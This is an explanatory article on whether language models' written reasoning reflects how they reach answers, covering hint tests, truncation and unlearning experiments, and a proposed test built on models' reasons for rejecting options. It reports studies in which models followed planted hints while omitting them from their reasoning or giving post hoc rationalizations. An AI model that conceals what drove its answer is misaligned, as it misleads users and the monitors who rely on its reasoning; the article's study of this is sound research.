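# Does a model's stated reasoning drive its answer? Tests that use its reasons for rejecting the other options

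## What does it mean for a model's reasoning to be faithful, and what do rejected options add?

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can write reasons along with their answers. People read those reasons to learn why a model answered as it did, and other models now read them to look for safety problems (Hase and Potts, 2026, *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*). Both uses assume that the written reasons are related to how the model reached its answer, which may not be true. One way to check is to examine the model's reasons for rejecting the other options.

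In an invented example, a model reads that a specimen has six legs, five eyes and no stinger, and has to choose between (A) spider, (B) beetle, (C) bee and (D) fly. The example uses a simplified table of four arthropods that Miller (2017) drew up for a different purpose in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*. The model picks D and explains that six legs and five eyes fit a fly. It adds that the specimen is not a spider, because spiders have eight legs; not a beetle, because beetles have two eyes; and not a bee, because bees have a stinger. Each of the last three is an elimination reason, a reason the model states for rejecting one particular option. The rejected option is called the rival.

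The model could have written all this before or after its final answer. Text that it writes before the answer is its chain of thought, and an account that it gives afterwards, when asked, is a self-explanation. A model produces its answer from all the text that precedes it, including its own, so a chain of thought can influence the answer. A self-explanation comes too late to do so and can at best be an accurate report.

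### Faithfulness, and three things that resemble it

Definitions of faithfulness usually start from Jacovi and Goldberg's (2020) *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (NLP is natural language processing). The paper defines an explanation's faithfulness as "how accurately it reflects the true reasoning process of the model". In the arthropod case, the reason for rejecting the bee is faithful if the missing stinger actually kept the model from answering C. It is unfaithful if the model would have picked D anyway, for example because it tends to pick the last option.

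This definition is incomplete because, as Jacovi and Goldberg admit, there is no standard account of what a model's reasoning process is or how to compare two such processes. Researchers instead test for consequences of faithfulness, relying on assumptions they usually leave unstated. One is that a model decides similarly on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Another is that some parts of the input matter more than others, and that each contributes independently. This second assumption underlies erasure tests, in which researchers delete the words that the explanation marks as important and check whether the decision changes. Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse the assumption, but researchers can use the same basic method on elimination reasons by treating them as claims, changing the input and observing the decision.

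Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg invent a system to show how much it can differ from faithfulness. The system explains each prediction by highlighting words in the input when the prediction is correct and punctuation marks when it is wrong, choosing them at random in both cases. Users would do better with this system than without it, since they would learn to distrust predictions explained by punctuation. Yet the highlights have nothing to do with how the model decides. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness by asking people how good an explanation is, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also think confusing plausibility with faithfulness is dangerous, and give the example of a judge who reads a convincing but unfaithful explanation of a prediction that a defendant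 will reoffend.

A reason is sound if it is correct about the subject. Suppose the model had rejected the bee because "bees have eight legs". That reason is false, but it is still faithful if the model relied on it. Unsound reasons for rejecting options are common. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, gave open language models short profiles of several candidates and collected their reasons for ruling candidates out. About 32% of the specific complaints named something as missing that the profile in fact contained. Some of those complaints may be faithful, since a model that overlooked a sentence could well have rejected the candidate for lacking what it described. Jacovi and Goldberg keep answer keys out of faithfulness tests for a related reason, which is that one should be able to explain a model's mistakes as well as its successes.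 Hase and Potts apply the same principle in training, where they reward a model for admitting that it followed a remark such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X", even if it keeps following such remarks.

Coherence, finally, is agreement between the conclusion of the reasoning text and the answer the model gives. It is easy to mistake for faithfulness, because when the text concludes D and the model answers D, the reasoning seems to have produced the answer. Suppose we add the professor's remark in favour of D to the arthropod question, and the remark alone determines the model's answer. The model may still write out reasons about legs, eyes and stingers. Those reasons are coherent, and in this case also sound and plausible, but they are not faithful. Hase and Potts call this pattern post hoc rationalization, in which the text interprets the evidence selectively to support the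 answer the model was going to give anyway.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. Any explanation simplifies what it explains, so a critic can always find an input on which the two diverge. They prefer to ask how faithful explanations are for a given model and task, or even for a single input. Elimination reasons can be judged even more finely, because a model could be faithful about the spider and unfaithful about the bee in the same answer.

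### Why this rather than that

The reasons against spider, beetle and bee are what philosophers call contrastive explanations. On this view, a "why" question has the form "why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact, or what happened, and Q is the foil, the alternative the questioner has in mind that did not happen. Here the fact is the answer "fly", and each rejected option is a foil.

In *Making a Difference*, the philosopher Lipton argues that a good answer to why one thing happened (the fact) rather than another (the foil) must cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil. His example is the philosopher David Lewis, who went to Monash University rather than to Oxford in 1979. Lewis went to Monash partly because it had invited him and partly because he wanted to be somewhere he had good friends. But he had good friends at Oxford too, so his friendships do not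 explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. The invitation does, provided that Oxford did not send one as well.

Lewis's own proposal was slightly different. He suggested citing a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. Lipton objects that this test is too permissive. Suppose Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis. The Monash invitation would still have helped bring him to Monash and would have played no part in a move to Oxford, so it passes the test, but it no longer explains why he went to Monash rather than Oxford.

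Under this condition, the model's main reason for D, that six legs and five eyes fit a fly, distinguishes the fly from only some of the other options. Both features separate it from the spider, and the eyes separate it from the beetle. Neither separates it from the bee, which also has six legs and five eyes in Miller's table, so the reason is true but can't explain why the answer is fly rather than bee. The missing stinger is the only detail in the description that can, though it doesn't separate the fly from the beetle, which also lacks one.

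Miller, a computer scientist, applied these ideas to AI in a survey of more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. His first main finding is that people ask why one thing happened instead of another. He sees this as an opportunity, because a system explaining a decision need only find what differs between the two cases. To explain why an image shows a beetle rather than a spider, it can cite the six legs and leave out eyes, wings and stingers. He also warns that two complete explanations side by side, one for each option, do not make a contrastive explanation, because the reader still has to find the difference.

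Miller later turned the condition into a formal definition, which *Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (2023) restates. The definition explains a pair, the fact and the foil, with another pair, $\langle X = x, X = x' \rangle$, which gives a variable's actual value and a contrasting value. In the fly and bee example, the variable is the stinger, and the values are "absent" and "present". The second value matters for testing because it specifies what to change.

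Miller reports the view that some "why" questions have no foil and just ask how a fact came about. When there is a foil, people rarely state it. Besch and Gerstenberg (2026), in *Why Someone Asked 'Why'*, give the example of the bank robber Willie Sutton, who was asked why he robbed banks and replied that the money was there. He explained why he robbed banks rather than other places, but the questioner wanted to know why he robbed anything at all. In their experiment, people and four language models read 15 short scenarios and picked the foil behind a "why" question. Llama-3.1-70B's top choice matched the top human choice in 12 scenarios, GPT-5.2's in 10 and Qwen2.5-7B's in 5. So a model asked an open question such as "why did you say that?" may address a different foil from the one the questioner had in mind. A multiple-choice question mostly avoids this problem because it lists the foils.

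Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, applied the idea to text classifiers, models that assign a text one label from a fixed list. Such a classifier turns the text into a vector $h$ and scores each label $i$ by the product $w_i^T h$, where $w_i$ is a set of learned weights for that label. For a choice between two labels, only the difference in scores matters, so one direction is enough:

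$$u = w_{\text{fact}} - w_{\text{foil}}$$

The model assigns the fact a higher probability than the foil exactly when $u^T h > 0$, so Jacovi and colleagues keep only the part of $h$ that lies along $u$. They test whether a feature matters to the contrast by removing it and measuring the change in the fact's share of the probability, $p_{\text{fact}} / (p_{\text{fact}} + p_{\text{foil}})$.

They tried this on a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither ("neutral"). Such models are known to rely on word overlap between the sentences when they answer "follows". Removing the information about overlap moved the share of "follows" by 0.433 when the foil was "neutral", but by only 0.006 when the foil was "contradicts". A list of important features without a foil would not have shown this difference. However, the researchers computed these contrasts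 from the model's internals, whereas an elimination reason is text the model writes, which could be wrong about the model.

### Why a reason against a named option is easier to test

*Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (2022) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which give the reason a model predicts one thing instead of another, from counterfactual explanations, which describe how to change the input so that the other thing becomes more likely. A reason for rejecting an option is contrastive, but it also implies a counterfactual. If a model rejects "bee" because the specimen has no stinger, then adding a stinger to the description should make "bee" more likely.

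The general reason for choosing D is that six legs and five eyes fit a fly. A tester could change the number of eyes and expect D to become less likely, but this reason doesn't imply which other option should become more likely. Worse, D might become less likely merely because the edit made the input odd. The reason against the bee yields a narrower prediction, that adding a stinger should make the bee more likely but have no effect on the spider, so the other options can serve as a comparison. Lipton makes much the same point about explanation in general. It is hard to say what would have been different beforehand if Johnson had not won the race, but the question becomes manageable if we stipulate that he lost to Christie.

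Real elimination reasons can be just as concrete. One of Rastogi's questions asked which of two films had the director who died later, and offered six films with short profiles. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, ruled out *The Hole in the Wall* because its profile did not mention the director's death. Anyone can check this against the profile, and a tester can add a sentence mentioning the death and ask again. Neither step requires judging whether the reason was a good one, which is a judgment Jacovi and Goldberg wanted faithfulness tests to avoid.

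The prediction is only that the rival should gain, not that it should win. Lipton concedes that in real life a fact and its foil seldom differ in just one way. If the description had also mentioned two wings, that would have counted against the bee too, since bees have four. A specimen given a stinger but still described as having two wings might reasonably remain a fly.

### Volunteered, requested and instructed eliminations

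How an elimination reason arises matters. Sometimes a model volunteers one while reasoning. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026), a paper on training models to find the best explanation for a set of observations, uses a second model to count such eliminations. It instructs the second model to count alternatives that the text rules out for a specific reason and to exclude empty dismissals such as "Option B is incorrect". The same distinction is useful here because an empty dismissal has no testable implications. Volunteered eliminations are the most natural evidence, but they are scarce. In Rastogi's pilot, which gave three models the same 40 questions, they appeared in 20.8% of cases.

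When Rastogi asked directly which candidate the model had ruled out and what its profile lacked, the figure rose to 72.5%. Accuracy was almost the same (68.4% without the request, 68.2% with it), and so was the share of complaints that the profile refuted. Asking therefore produces many more reasons of apparently the same quality, but those reasons may not have existed before the request. A model that rejected the bee for no reason it could state can still make up a reason, such as the stinger, when asked.

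A third possibility is to tell the model to eliminate options before it answers. *Decisions by Discrimination* (2026), on medical multiple-choice questions, cites a 2023 method by Ma and Du that makes elimination part of answering. Unlike an explanation written afterwards, these eliminations can influence the answer. But the instruction may also change the decision being studied. *Would an LLM Match into a Residency?* (2026), which tested open models on the Spanish examination for medical residents, found that asking for a reason for each option changes the answers. A model told to work through spider, beetle and bee may report its reasoning about each one faithfully and still reach D differently than when it replies with only a letter.

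## How do researchers test whether a chain of thought drives the answer?

Most research on faithfulness is about the answer a model chose, not the options it rejected. The basic method is to change one thing and check whether the model responds as it would if its stated reasoning reflected how it decides. Some tests plant a hint in the question, some cut or corrupt the reasoning text, and others change the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that store what the model knows. These tests catch different failures, and a model can do well on one and badly on another.

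### Planting a hint in the question

Turpin and colleagues introduced the hint test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added a hint to the prompt that favoured one answer, such as an opinion attributed to an authority, or worked examples in which the position of the answer followed a pattern. They then checked whether the chain of thought mentioned the hint. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), the hints systematically changed models' answers on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, but the reasoning didn't mention them.

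Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) applied the test to reasoning models, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. In *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, they report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. The rates fell to 20% and 29% on potentially harmful prompts, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic study finds language models often hide their reasoning process*, and also fell as questions became more complex. The unfaithful chains of thought were longer than the faithful ones. Chen and colleagues caution that the models did not need a chain of thought for these tasks. A model that had to work out its answer in writing might find it harder to leave out what it used.

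Young extended the test to twelve open-weight models, which anyone can download. Each model answered a four-option question first without a hint, then with a hint towards a randomly chosen wrong option. A hint counted as influential only if the model changed its answer to the hinted option. In those cases, another model, Claude Sonnet 4, read the chain of thought and judged whether the tested model had acknowledged the hint as a reason for its answer. The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced cases in which it had.

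The experiment used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The five kinds that add text produced 10,276 influenced cases. The overall faithfulness rate was 69.7%, but it ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size predicted almost none of the variation. Models acknowledged a hint from a stolen answer key in 79.4% of influenced cases, an expert's opinion in 53.9%, and a claim that the model itself had given the answer in an earlier conversation in 35.5%. Young suggests that safety training may encourage models to discuss rule-breaking openly, while deferring to an expert or to one's own past answer is more awkward to admit, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

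A rough keyword count found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' reasoning traces but only 28.6% of their final responses to the user. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. A user who sees only the final response could therefore miss an influence recorded in the reasoning trace.

DeepSeek R1 scored 74.8% in this study, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues reported. Young attributes the gap to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader standard for what counts as acknowledgement. A companion paper, Young's *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), shows how much that standard can matter by running three classifiers on the same 10,276 cases. The first searched for phrases such as "the professor suggested" and classed 74.4% of the cases as faithful. The second ran the same search, then had a panel of three language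 models judge the cases where it found nothing, and classed 82.6% as faithful. The third, Claude Sonnet 4, judged whether the hint served as a reason for the answer and classed 69.7% as faithful.

The disagreement was greatest for the expert's opinion, where the search-and-panel method classified 97.3% of cases as faithful and Claude Sonnet 4 classified 53.9%. Their agreement was barely better than chance, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.06 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Of the cases they disagreed on, the search-and-panel method classified 883 as faithful and Claude classified 2. The choice of classifier also changed the models' ranking, with Qwen3.5-27B dropping from first to seventh and OLMo-3.1-32B rising from ninth to third.

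In a typical disputed text, the model mentions that the professor suggested B, then says that its own analysis of the chemistry also led to B. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgement, but Claude Sonnet 4 does not, because the text presents the professor's view as incidental. Young considers both readings defensible and had no human judgments to decide between them. Claude Sonnet 4's stricter reading seems closer to the purpose of the test, though. In all these cases the model had abandoned its earlier answer for the professor's, so its claim to have reached that answer independently is probably false.

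Planted hints are also artificial. Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) looked for post hoc rationalization on prompts without them, and their abstract gives rates of 13% for GPT-4o-mini and 0.04% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking. The 0.04% is compatible with the 25% above because the 25% is the share of successful hints that the model disclosed, and we don't know how often such influences occur in ordinary use.

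A hint test can reveal an influence that the reasoning leaves out, but it reveals little about whether the stated reasons affected the answer. In the arthropod question, a model that picks "fly" because of a professor's remark but writes only about the stinger has given an incomplete explanation. The stinger might still have counted against the bee, with the remark deciding among the other options, or it might have had no effect. We couldn't tell which even if the model fully admitted the professor's influence, because the test changes the case for the fly but not the case against the bee.

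### Changing the reasoning text

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) changed the model's reasoning while keeping the question the same. They tested a 175-billion-parameter assistant on eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 chains of thought per question, which averaged about four sentences each.

In one test, the researchers gave the model none of its chain of thought, then the first sentence, then the first two, and so on, and had it answer each time. If the model gives its final answer after the first sentence, the later sentences probably did not influence it. In another test, a second model rewrote one sentence to include a mistake, and the first model continued reasoning from there to an answer. For both tests, the researchers computed how often the answer differed from the original, averaged over the points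 at which they intervened. A score of 0 means the intervention never changed the answer.

| Question set | Score when cut short | Score with a mistake added | Change in accuracy from reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 0.44 | 0.52 | +15.32 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | +1.02 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | +3.77 |
| HellaSwag (text completion) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.69 |
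| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | +4.38 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | +2.71 |
| ARC Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | +2.28 |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | +0.77 |

On the three science sets, the chain of thought changed the final answer less than 10% of the time, compared with more than 60% on AQuA. Answers did not consistently depend more on the reasoning where it improved accuracy more. On LogiQA, the reasoning barely improved accuracy, but the answers depended on it more than they did on any other set except AQuA. Lanham and colleagues suggest that a model relies on its chain of thought when it can't easily do the task without one. This would fit their finding that larger, more capable models were less faithful on most of the tasks.

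In two further tests, Lanham and colleagues examined whether reasoning might help in ways other than through what it says. One possibility is that a longer text gives the model more computation before it answers. They replaced the reasoning with rows of dots, up to the length of the longest chain, and found no gain in accuracy. Another possibility is that the exact wording carries information that a human reader can't see. They had a model paraphrase the beginning of the reasoning and had the original model write the rest, and performance stayed about the same.

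One of their examples also shows that corrupted reasoning can move a model away from one answer without explaining why it chose another. In the question, 30% of an invented population own a television and 24% of those owners have at least four, so 7.2% of the population own at least four, which is option D. The second model changed the 24% to 20%. The first model then calculated 6%, which was not among the options, and chose C, 4.67%, so it clearly used the changed text. Lanham and colleagues cite this example when they say that the model often picks the option closest to its result in such cases, but 7.2% is slightly closer to 6% than 4.67% is.

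Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, intervene on one sentence at a time. A sentence is necessary if removing it changes the answer, and sufficient if the model reaches the same answer from that sentence alone. They combine the rates of the two into a score:

$$\text{SLRC} = \text{necessity} \times (1 - \text{sufficiency})$$

Step-level reasoning capacity (SLRC) is high when most sentences matter (high necessity) and none is enough by itself (low sufficiency). On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, OpenAI's o4-mini had a necessity of 87.5% and a sufficiency of 1.7%, for a score of 0.860. GPT-5.4 had a necessity of 8.8% and a sufficiency of 80.3%, for a score of 0.017. Basu and Chakraborty tested 16 large models and concluded that most write "decorative" reasoning, except those trained by reinforcement learning to reason. Their evidence that this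 training explains the difference is weaker than their measurements, because they classed Grok-4's reasoning mode as lacking such training partly because of how it behaved in the test.

Low necessity is also hard to interpret. Kimi-K2.5 solved 2% of the mathematics problems without reasoning and 96% with it, so it needed the reasoning, yet removing a sentence changed its answer only 1.4% of the time. Basu and Chakraborty call this scaffolding and infer that the specific steps are arbitrary. But a chain of thought often repeats its intermediate results. If a later sentence restates a number, removing the sentence that first derived it will not change the answer, even though the model needed that sentence to find the number.

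The most relevant result for rejected options comes from artificial tasks in which the researchers controlled the evidence. When a film review contained a single cue, removing a sentence of the reasoning changed Claude Opus's answer 3% of the time. When the cues conflicted, as in "terrible acting but beautiful story", this rose to 35%. DeepSeek-V3.2 went from 8% to 28% and GPT-OSS-120B from 18% to 30%. Rejecting a tempting option also involves weighing conflicting evidence, so the reasons for rejecting it may matter more on close questions than on easy ones. Telling DeepSeek-V3.2 to explain why each step was necessary had a much smaller effect, raising necessity from 14.1% to 15.4%.

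These tests can show that the answer depends on the reasoning text, or on one sentence of it. They are less useful for checking the stated reason for rejecting a particular option. If we delete "it is not a bee, because bees have a stinger" and the model still answers "fly", the deleted reason may have had no effect on the answer. But the question still describes a specimen with no stinger, and the model still has the information that bees have one, so it could reject the bee for the same reason without writing it down. If the answer does change, the tests score a switch to "bee" the same as a switch to "spider", although only a switch to "bee" would support the stated reason.

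### Erasing a step from the model's weights

Deleting a reasoning step from a model's text does not remove the knowledge from its weights (also called parameters). Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025) start from this problem in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*. They distinguish contextual faithfulness, whether the answer follows the written reasoning, from parametric faithfulness, whether the written reasoning matches what is stored in the weights. To test parametric faithfulness, they try to remove that knowledge from the weights.

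The model first answers a question and writes a chain of thought, which the researchers split into sentences. For each sentence, they use a method called unlearning, which trains a separate copy of the model to assign lower probability to that sentence's content words while keeping its output on other text close to the original model's. They then have the altered copy answer the same question without writing any reasoning. If unlearning any one of the sentences changes the answer, they count the chain of thought as faithful. The test works only for questions that the original model answers the same way with and without reasoning, because otherwise the model may have reached the two answers in different ways.

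Unlearning could also change answers by damaging the model, so the researchers ran checks. Unlearning reduced the probability of the target sentence by an average of 18.7% to 72.1%, depending on the model and dataset. The altered models gave the same answers as before to between 94.8% and 99.5% of a set of other questions from the same dataset, and their accuracy on MMLU barely changed.

Across four models of roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters and four datasets, the share of chains that counted as faithful under the unlearning test ranged from 22% to 71%. In 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, this share was higher than the share found by adding mistakes to the text. For example, with LLaMA-3-8B on OpenBookQA, unlearning changed the answer in 44% of cases and an added mistake changed it in 18%. Tutek and colleagues take these results as a sign that text interventions may underestimate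 faithfulness.

Some of that difference could be accidental. The chains had about five sentences each, and a chain counted as faithful if unlearning any one of them changed the answer. If each round of unlearning changed 3% of answers for unrelated reasons, about 14% of five-sentence chains would count as faithful by chance. This rough estimate would not account for most of the higher figures. But the checks used other questions, so they don't show how often unlearning an irrelevant sentence would change the answer to the same question. *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought* (Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues, 2026) examines the effect of the unlearning itself.

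An unchanged answer is also ambiguous, because the unlearning may have failed, the model may have had another valid route to the same answer, or the reasoning may have been unfaithful. Tutek and colleagues therefore treat their rate as a lower bound, provided that the changes they observe come from the intended intervention. They also asked people to rate how well individual steps supported the model's answer, and found only a weak correlation (0.15) between those ratings and the effect of unlearning the step.

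Unlearning tests come closest to showing whether a model's reason for rejecting an option affected its answer. If a model unlearns that bees have stingers and then answers "bee", its stated reason for rejecting the bee probably contributed to its original answer. Tutek and colleagues show one case in which a single round of unlearning moved all the probability from the original answer to two of the alternatives, and the model's new chain of thought contained an argument against the old answer. However, they did not predict which alternatives would gain probability, and their main measure counts any change of answer. The stinger reason also combines a fact about bees, which is in the model's weights, with a fact about the specimen, which is in the question. Unlearning can remove only the first, so testing the second requires editing the question.

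### Do the text and weight measures agree?

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, trained models to score well on one measure of faithfulness and checked whether their scores on the others improved. If all the measures captured the same property, training on any of them should raise the rest. In their procedure, FaithMATE, a model writes several chains of thought for each question, and the researchers rank them by one measure. They then train the model either to imitate the highest-scoring chain or to prefer it to the lowest-scoring one.

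The researchers tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on questions from OpenBookQA and LogiQA. They left out hint tests because Young had found that the results were sensitive to the choice of classifier. For the text measures, they used the four interventions of Lanham and colleagues and compared which words in the question influenced the answer with which influenced the reasoning.

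Training on one of the four text interventions improved scores on another in 45 of 72 cases on OpenBookQA and 51 of 72 on LogiQA, somewhat more than the half expected if the training had no consistent effect. However, training models to respond to added mistakes worsened their scores on the paraphrasing measure in 8 of 12 cases. Sun and colleagues suggest that this is because a model scores well on the mistake test by changing its answer when the text changes, but scores well on the paraphrase test by keeping the same answer.

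Agreement between the text measures and the weight-based unlearning measure was better. Training on text measures improved the unlearning measure in 40 of 48 cases. Training on the unlearning measure improved the text measures in 24 of 30 cases on OpenBookQA and 23 of 25 on LogiQA. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend the unlearning measure as the more reliable training target. The gains were small, though, averaging 0.013 for imitation and 0.020 for preference training across all measures, on scales with a maximum of 1.

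The researchers also read the chains of thought that improved most. There was very little overlap between those that gained on the text measures and those that gained on the unlearning measure. The text gains came mainly from coherence, meaning that the reasoning agreed better with the answer. In one example, Qwen2.5-7B had to pick a good strategy for improving health. It chose a spa trip while arguing that a spa might not do much for general health. After training, it chose the spa trip again and explained that rest is good for health. The new explanation fits the answer better, but the model might have chosen the spa trip for the same unstated reason both times. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they have no record of a model's actual reasoning to check the measures against, so they can show how far the measures agree but not which is right.

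## How does a test built on the rejected options work?

A test built on the rejected options predicts which option should gain, which most tests of the reasoning text or the weights don't do. If that option does gain, control edits help to rule out other explanations.

### From the stated reason to the second answer

A tester starts by recording which option the model chooses and, where possible, the probability it gives each one. The next step is to get a reason for each rejected option. (Rastogi asked for only one per question.)

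Some of these reasons are no use for the test. "The beetle fits less well than the fly" ranks two options but names nothing a tester could supply. Rastogi found afterwards that 15.7% of the test items relied on rejections like this. When the profile already contradicts the model's complaint about an option, the tester has nothing to add. Rastogi also left out questions where the model had rejected the correct answer, 18.8% of those attempted.

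For each remaining reason, the tester writes down which option should gain and which should stay the same, then makes a repair edit, a change to the input that supplies what the rival lacked according to that reason. To repair the profile of *The Hole in the Wall*, the film that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had ruled out in the earlier example, Rastogi took a sentence about a director's death from another candidate's profile, swapped in this film's title and added it. According to the new sentence, the director died in 2010 and this was Rollin's final film. That is false, since Maxwell Karger directed it, but the edit still supplies the missing detail, because the model's only stated objection was that the profile didn't mention a death.

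A program then checked each edit. The named fact had to be absent from the profile before the edit and present afterwards. The question, the order of the options and the correct answer's profile had to stay the same, and no profile could list a death date earlier than the birth date.

The model then answers the edited question in a new conversation that doesn't include its first answer or its reasons. If those were included, it might repeat its choice to stay consistent, or take the edit as a sign that the choice was wrong.

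The tester also repeats the unedited question to measure how much the answers vary without any edit. Rastogi had the models always output their most probable next token (a word or part of a word), and all 1,264 unedited repeats gave the original choice. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested Jev, an online model that returns a probability for each option. In one experiment, however, three identical requests gave differing probabilities for 39.5% of items. They ran each version of a question twice to estimate this noise, then subtracted it from the effects they measured.

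### What the two controls rule out

If the rival gains after the repair edit, the added fact may not be the cause. The edit also made the rival's profile longer and put an unexpected sentence in it, which might draw the model's attention regardless of its content. The content control tests this by putting an irrelevant sentence of similar length in the same place. After the repair edit, the model had switched to *The Hole in the Wall* and cited the new sentence. When Rastogi instead added a sentence describing the film as the 39th season of a Chilean football league, the model kept its original choice and again cited the missing death as a reason against the film. On this question, an extra sentence alone was not enough to change the choice.

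The football sentence is much stranger than the one about the director's death, so the two differ in more than relevance. A sentence about the film's running time would have been a closer match.

The location control makes the same edit to an option that the model did not mention. Rastogi used *The Subterraneans*, whose profile also lacked the director's date of death, and the model again kept its choice. This control checks whether the model tends to favor profiles with dates in them. If it did, adding a date of death would help any film, and a gain for *The Hole in the Wall* would not show that the missing date had counted against that film in particular.

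A gain for both films would be harder to interpret. The model might favor any profile with a date, or it might be applying a general rule of rejecting any film whose profile lacks the director's date of death. In the second case, its stated reason would be true, since both profiles lacked that date. So the location control can show that an effect is specific to one rival, but the stated reason could still be true if the effect isn't specific.

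Which film a sentence is added to can also affect the answer, whatever the sentence says. When asked what they ruled out, models tend to name their second choice, and it takes only a small change to make them switch to it. A tester who compares the repair edit at the two films could therefore judge a stated reason faithful when the model was merely close to choosing that film. To avoid this, the tester can add the irrelevant sentence at both films too, which gives four edits. At each film, the tester subtracts the effect of the irrelevant sentence from that of the repair edit to find how much the content mattered, then compares the two results. Rastogi made all four edits but compared them only in pairs.

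### Measuring the content effect

The simplest readout is to count how often the model switches to the rival. This misses cases where the rival gains a lot but still loses. If the tester can see the probabilities, a better measure is available. Suppose each option $i$ has a score $s_i$, and the model turns scores into probabilities with the formula

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Language models compute the probability of each possible next token in this way. The same form appears in theories of human choice, where, as Rajput and colleagues explain, it follows from an axiom by Luce. Its main consequence is that the ratio between two options' probabilities depends only on their own scores. The logarithm of that ratio, called the log-odds, is the difference between the scores. For a rival $r$ and the originally chosen option $c$,

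$$L = \ln \frac{p_r}{p_c} = s_r - s_c$$

The content effect is the change in $L$ under the repair edit minus the change under the content control:

$$\text{content effect} = (L_{\text{repair}} - L_{\text{original}}) - (L_{\text{control}} - L_{\text{original}})$$

The original value cancels out, but it is worth recording because it shows whether the irrelevant sentence had an effect of its own. Option $c$ stays the same even if the model switches.

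In an invented example, options A, B and C have scores of 2, 1 and 0, so the model chooses A. The model's stated reason for rejecting B is that B lacks something. Supplying what is missing raises B's score by 0.6, and adding an irrelevant sentence raises it by 0.1. In the table's second case, B starts at 1.5 and everything else is the same.

| B's original score | Version of the question | A | B | C | Log-odds of B against A |
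|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original | 0.67 | 0.24 | 0.09 | −1.0 |
| 1 | Content control | 0.65 | 0.26 | 0.09 | −0.9 |
| 1 | Repair edit | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.4 |
| 1.5 | Original | 0.57 | 0.35 | 0.08 | −0.5 |
| 1.5 | Content control | 0.55 | 0.37 | 0.07 | −0.4 |
| 1.5 | Repair edit | 0.45 | 0.49 | 0.06 | +0.1 |

The content effect is 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 in both cases, so the missing fact multiplied B's odds against A by about 1.65. When B starts at 1, the model still chooses A after the repair edit, and a tester who counts switches records no effect. When B starts at 1.5, the repair edit switches the choice to B and the control does not, so the tester records a success. The stated reason mattered equally in both cases, and the results differ because A had a smaller lead in the second.

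Differences in probability have a milder version of the same problem. With B starting at 1, the repair edit leaves B 11 percentage points higher than the control does. If B started at −2, the same content effect of 0.5 would make a difference of only about 1 point.

Log-odds have practical drawbacks. Some services don't report probabilities, and others round them. Jev rounds to two decimal places and often returns zero, whose logarithm is undefined, so Rajput and colleagues first added 0.005 to each probability. A model's probabilities may also disagree with what it writes. Rastogi measured the probability that Llama would choose the letter for *The Hole in the Wall* if it had to answer immediately. The probability was 0.055 originally, 0.079 after the repair edit and 0.089 after the irrelevant sentence, so the content effect was slightly negative by this measure, even though the repair edit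 had changed the written choice.

### One table for all the reasons

If the model gives a reason against every rejected option, the tester can repair the options one at a time by editing the reason against each, and measure every option after each edit. The results form a table with a row for each edited reason and a column for each option. The table is meant to illustrate what "specific" means and is not an established measure.

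Imagine a model that really does classify arthropods by legs, eyes and stinger, and whose score for each option is the number of those features that match the description. The specimen has six legs, five eyes and no stinger, so the fly scores 3, the beetle and the bee 2 each, and the spider 1. Assume too that irrelevant edits have no effect. The content effects, measured against the fly, are then:

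| Edit to the description | Spider | Beetle | Bee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight legs instead of six | +2 | 0 | 0 |
| Two eyes instead of five | +1 | +2 | 0 |
| A stinger instead of none | 0 | 0 | +2 |

Each edit moves its own option by 2, because that option gains a match and the fly loses one. Most of the other entries are 0, but the spider gains 1 when the specimen has two eyes. Spiders have eight eyes, so the new description fits the spider no better than the old one did, but it fits the fly worse, which narrows the gap. Even a model that decides exactly as it says can therefore produce a side effect, so we should expect a specific reason to move mainly its own option, but not only that one.

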